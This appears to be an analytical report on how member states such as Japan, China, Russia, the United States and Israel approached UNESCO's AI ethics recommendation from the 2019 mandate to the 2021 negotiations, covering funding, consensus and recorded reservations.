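At the General Conference, heads of delegation could make a national statement between 13 and 18 November. UNESCO limited them to six minutes and asked them to aim for 99 words a minute, so each had about 600 words to cover every subject, from world heritage to the budget. It planned to post the texts online every day. Readers can look for what France, Germany, the United Kingdom, India, the European Union or the African group said in 2019 in those texts, the Board's summary records and the SHS Commission's report.

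A speech that leaves out AI is weak evidence of a country's position on the project. Japan was one of the main backers, but the summary of its statement by its education ministry, MEXT, does not mention AI. The summary covers the fire at Shuri Castle in Okinawa, education, the Olympics and the review of UNESCO's register of documentary heritage.

### Japan and the debate in November

Japan's position is the easiest to trace, because its education ministry (MEXT) publishes the papers of the national commission for UNESCO. MEXT wrote in a draft policy before the General Conference that Japan had supported UNESCO's work on AI ethics from an early stage. The ministry paid for a first roundtable on genome editing and AI in September 2018. The foreign ministry paid for a high-level meeting on AI ethics in March 2019 and sent a parliamentary vice-minister. The March meeting was evidently the Paris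 conference at which Hochschild warned about non-binding agreements, since Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019) describes that conference as a collaboration between UNESCO and the Japanese government.

Chakchouk, UNESCO's assistant director-general responsible for its AI initiatives, called Japan a very important supporter of the organisation at a symposium in Kyoto (2018, *持続可能な開発のための、信頼できる人間中心の AI に向かって*). He was a guest in the country, so the praise probably partly reflects politeness.

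According to the draft policy, an instrument on AI ethics was also a chance to get Japanese thinking and values into international rules, so Japan needed to take part from the drafting stage. The government had completed its own principles for a "human-centric" AI society in March 2019. In a summary of the policy, MEXT based Japan's contribution on those principles and noted that Japan paid the second-largest share of UNESCO's budget.

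The policy welcomes UNESCO's work towards a possible "normative document" but does not specify whether it should be a declaration, a recommendation or a convention. This is good evidence that Japan wanted an instrument, but not that Japan preferred a particular form.

Japan's education ministry, MEXT, reported that when member states discussed the AI item in November, many supported a recommendation and most speeches were favourable. Japan also spoke and mentioned its contribution to the work. The ministry does not name the other speakers or describe the speeches that were not favourable.

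Japan had helped to pay for the project, so its ministry had some reason to describe the reception favorably. But the ministry's report also openly describes how a proposal to drop the 2021 deadline for open science divided member states. The Conference eventually asked for an open science draft at the earliest possible session, preferably the 41st, and stressed that member states should lead the process. It adopted the AI resolution without amendment. This difference is probably the best available evidence that AI was less contentious than open science.

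The assistant director-general for social and human sciences opened the AI item by thanking Japan for $60,000 towards the initial study, then thanked the Netherlands, South Korea, Russia and Peking University. Japan continued to provide funding after the decision. On 2 and 3 December, less than a week after the Conference closed, UNESCO held two more roundtables on genome editing and AI with special funding from the Japanese education ministry, according to Bélaud's *WFEO Secretariat report* for the World Federation of Engineering Organizations.

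Funding a study or a meeting shows that a government wanted the discussion to happen, but does not commit it to the result. Russia is the clearest example. It was among the funders thanked in 2019, but in 2021 it had more recorded objections to the text than almost any other state.

The views of developing countries are harder to attribute because MEXT does not identify the Board members who had those countries' needs added to the AI decision in October 2019.

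### China and Slovenia

China made its own proposal on AI at the Board's April session. Item 44, which China alone sponsored, concerned using AI to speed up progress towards the UN's 2030 goal of quality education for all. The item was added late. The provisional agenda of 8 March stops at item 43, and item 44 first appears in UNESCO's *Comments by the Director-General on items presented by Member States* (2019), dated 20 March.

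Azoulay welcomed the proposal. Her comments dealt mostly with teaching, skills and the position of girls and women, but she added that AI in education raised ethical questions, such as the security and privacy of learners' data. She thanked China for co-organising a conference in Beijing from 16 to 18 May, and hoped that its outcome document would express an international consensus on what AI could do for education. The outcome document was UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019).

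China clearly wanted UNESCO to be active on AI, but neither item 44 nor the conference shows whether it also wanted a recommendation on ethics. The two Board items had different purposes, so there is no good reason to treat China's proposal as a rival to Azoulay's. The word "consensus" in the Beijing title refers to the outcome of an education conference, not to a text that went through the procedure for a UNESCO recommendation.

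Slovenia offered to host an International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence. The offer was item 18.II on UNESCO's April agenda, among proposals for "category 2" centres, which work under UNESCO's auspices in a host country. The Secretariat assigned it to the Finance and Administrative Commission. Like China's proposal, the offer shows an interest in AI but not a position on the instrument. In 2021, Slovenia's representative Meta Bole became one of the four vice-chairs of the special committee that negotiated the instrument.

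### The United States and Israel

The United States and Israel did not take part in the 2019 decision as members because both had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after a state gives notice, so both must have given notice in 2017, before Azoulay launched the AI project. They therefore cannot have left in reaction to the project, and their departure does not indicate how they would have voted.

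Citizens of a country outside UNESCO could still contribute. For example, the Israeli engineer Hagit Messer-Yaron served in COMEST's working group as an expert, not as a representative of Israel. The United States sent observers to the special committee in 2021. The Holy See was the only other non-member state there, according to UNESCO. As an observer, the United States could follow the negotiations but had no vote when the Conference adopted the text that November.

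The United States rejoined on 10 July 2023, according to a MEXT paper on the 42nd General Conference. In July 2025 it again gave notice that it would leave. MEXT's *ユネスコ（UNESCO）の動向と我が国の協力について* (2025) gives the end of December 2026 as its departure date. Israel had not returned by November 2025, when MEXT published that overview.

The United States, which has the largest AI companies, was not a member of UNESCO when the General Conference decided to draft the recommendation or when it adopted it. This weakens the claim that UNESCO's near-universal membership made it the natural place for a global text, although its members did include China, Japan and most of Europe.

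### How much does consensus show?

The Conference probably adopted the AI resolution by consensus, which would mean that no member objected strongly enough to force a vote. But a government that joins a consensus may be enthusiastic or indifferent, or may dislike the proposal and see no point in fighting it.

Consensus was also UNESCO's preferred way of deciding on "all topics, even the most sensitive", according to UNESCO Uganda's summary of the session, which reports that even the resolutions on the Middle East passed by consensus. The consensus on AI therefore cannot show that member states held the same views about it.

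A later vote shows how consensus can hide a lack of support. In October 2022, the Executive Board voted on continued support for UNESCO's work in Ukraine. Of its 58 members, 29 voted in favour, one voted against, 24 abstained and four were absent, according to MEXT's *第 215 回ユネスコ執行委員会について（結果報告）* (2023). If the one opponent had stayed silent and nobody had asked for a vote, the decision would have passed by consensus, and the result would not have shown the 24 abstentions. Ukraine was a far more divisive subject than AI ethics, so these numbers don't indicate how many states had doubts in 2019.

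A government that agrees to a text may not follow it. The 2021 Recommendation opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but Inter Press Service pointed out when the General Conference adopted it that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance.

### Reservations in 2021

The special committee's negotiations in 2021 left a much better record of disagreement. By then, governments were arguing about the wording of a draft, so a reservation from June 2021 does not show that a state had opposed the mandate in November 2019.

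The UNESCO report records strong general support for the draft and for UNESCO as the right forum, but identifies supporters only as "most Member States" or "many". The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, attributes views to seven of the 102 participating states: Russia, Iran, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan, Poland and Morocco. Most of them had asked her to record a concern.

Russia proposed adding the words "on a voluntary basis" to the paragraph that asks states to apply the Recommendation. Several states thought this was obvious because a recommendation is non-binding, but the committee accepted the addition. When the committee discussed the role of businesses, it cited those words as a reason not to weaken the text much further.

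Russia also objected to the section on monitoring and evaluation. It argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job and that such a long section was premature. It wanted UNESCO to provide ethical impact assessments and readiness assessments only "upon request". Many states disagreed and pointed out that the draft already limited this work to "interested Member States". By 2021, at least one large member wanted less of the follow-up that had led other members to favor a Recommendation in 2019.

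Russia and Iran wanted to remove a reference to the "precedence of human rights" from a paragraph on social diversity, but the committee kept it as a compromise. The same two delegations asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data.

Other named positions were narrower:

| State | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK and Singapore | Preferred the wording on privacy in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | The text treats privacy as a right, in different words |
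| Singapore | A duty to share code or datasets, without saying with whom, might harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity | The committee kept the sentence |
| Japan | Future discussion of legal personality for AI systems should remain open | The committee kept the statement that AI systems should not have it |
| Poland and Morocco | International law should comply with constitutions, not "constitutional practice" | The committee kept "constitutional practice" |
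| Russia and Iran | Protection for whistle-blowers had no equivalent in their laws | The committee kept it |
| Russia | Not all countries recognise "gender diversity" | The committee kept the term |
| Iran | The text should mention unilateral coercive measures, which hinder AI development in the countries they target | The committee refused, but added a reference to multilateralism |

Japan's entry is useful to compare with its hopes from 2019. Japan had funded the work and joined in early, but it still failed to get its way on a point it considered important enough to put on record.

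Iran had more success with the preamble, where it obtained a separate paragraph on the UN Charter and, with other states, a reference to the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development. Iran argued that the right to development mattered especially to developing countries because AI would directly affect their development.

China, which the June report does not name, joined Russia and others in raising further technical amendments at the General Conference in November, according to Japan's communications ministry. Many other states welcomed the draft, and some developing countries said they hoped for future support.
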